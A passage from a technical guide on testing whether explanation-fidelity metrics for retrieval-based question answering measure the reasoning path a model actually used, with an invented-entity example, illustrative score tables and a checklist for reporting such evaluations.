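The same design can work for retrieved evidence, for example by using facts that contradict the model's parametric memory. *FIDES* (2026) does this with questions to which a model already has a strong answer. But capable models may detect the altered fact. In about a quarter of cases in tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B gave the passage's value but flagged it as wrong.

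Invented entities avoid this conflict because the model has no memorized facts about them. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual and fictitious documents made from the same templates, so the two versions share a structure but differ in whether memorized facts can help.

For example, take the question "In which country was the director of *Velmora* born?", about an invented film. The retriever finds five triples:

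- (Velmora, directed by, Tavin Orsk)
- (Orsk, born in, Peldra)
- (Peldra, located in, Drennia)
- (Orsk, born at, Ilvane Hospital)
- (Ilvane Hospital, located in, Drennia)

Both prompts contain the first triple, to which prompt A adds the two about the town and prompt B adds the two about the hospital. Both also contain a few unrelated triples that name other countries, so that the model can't guess "Drennia" just because it is the only country mentioned. The model should answer "Drennia" both times, and it can't have used a route that was missing from its prompt.

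The evaluator now scores two explanations on each prompt, one giving the town route and one giving the hospital route. A metric passes only if the town explanation scores higher on prompt A and the hospital explanation scores higher on prompt B. The scores below are illustrative.

| Metric | Prompt A: town, hospital | Prompt B: town, hospital | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path precision against all five triples | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0 of 2 |
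| Cosine similarity to all five triples | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.84, 0.81 | 1 of 2 |
| Whether the answer changes without the explanation's last two triples | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 of 2 |

Swapping the explanations is essential because the cosine score always favors the town explanation. It passes with prompt A only for that reason, and it fails with prompt B.

Before using a pair, the evaluator should check that the model follows its route. With prompt A, moving Peldra to another country should change the model's answer to that country. If it doesn't, the evaluator should exclude the pair and count the exclusion.

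This is a minimum test. Path precision against the logged prompt would also pass, because two of the three triples in the wrong explanation are missing from the prompt. In a harder test, the evaluator puts both routes in the prompt and moves the town and the hospital to other countries, one at a time, to see which change affects the answer. A metric computed from the same changes will automatically match the resulting labels, so the evaluator should use this test only for metrics that work differently.

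Artificial explanations may also be easier to detect than real ones. Angdembay and colleagues gave models the correct answer and told them to justify it. Detectors trained on the models' internal activations recognized these justifications, but did no better than chance on reasoning that people had labeled unfaithful. An evaluator should therefore include explanations the system wrote itself and report those results separately.

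### The minimum report

A fidelity claim should include enough detail for a reader to judge what was measured. The table uses an invented evaluation of 500 questions.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaning measured | Use of the stated path, not support or surrogate fit |
| Test of the metric | 200 known-reason pairs: 140 wins, 40 losses, 20 ties |
| Controls | The answer changed after 61% of path removals and 6% of irrelevant removals; 12% of answers were correct with no graph |
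| Repeat noise | 4% of answers changed when nothing else did |
| Interval | A difference of 55 points between path and irrelevant removals, with a 95% interval of 50 to 60 |
| Thresholds | A change means a different entity after matching aliases; the rule was set on 50 other questions |
| Cost | Five conditions with five runs each, or 12,500 answers |
| Exclusions | 100 of the original 600 questions, because the system gave no path |

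If the evaluation uses a judge, the report should also include its exact prompt and model version.

To calculate the interval, the evaluator should resample whole questions, because repeated runs of the same question are not independent. Treating the five runs as separate questions could make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. Angdembay and colleagues got almost the same interval with both methods, but their dataset had about four explanations per question, each from a different model, and repeated runs of one model are likely to be more alike.

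A model's answers can vary when the same question is repeated, which can also make the known reasons used to test a metric unreliable. In another test, Angdembay and colleagues collected questions that a model answered wrongly at first but correctly when given a hint at the right answer, and treated the hint as the cause of the change. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B the same questions again without the hint, it got 59% right, so the hint may not have caused the change in those cases.

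The cases a test excludes can matter as much as the result it measures. Abbas and colleagues discarded 19% to 24% of their cases because the answer contained neither the original value nor the false one. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane needed the model to answer correctly and in the right format, so they could use 224 of 250 questions with their larger model but only 120 with the smaller one. In the invented evaluation, the answer changed on 61% of the 500 questions tested. If the 100 excluded questions had also been tested, the rate for all 600 could have been anywhere from 51% to 68%.
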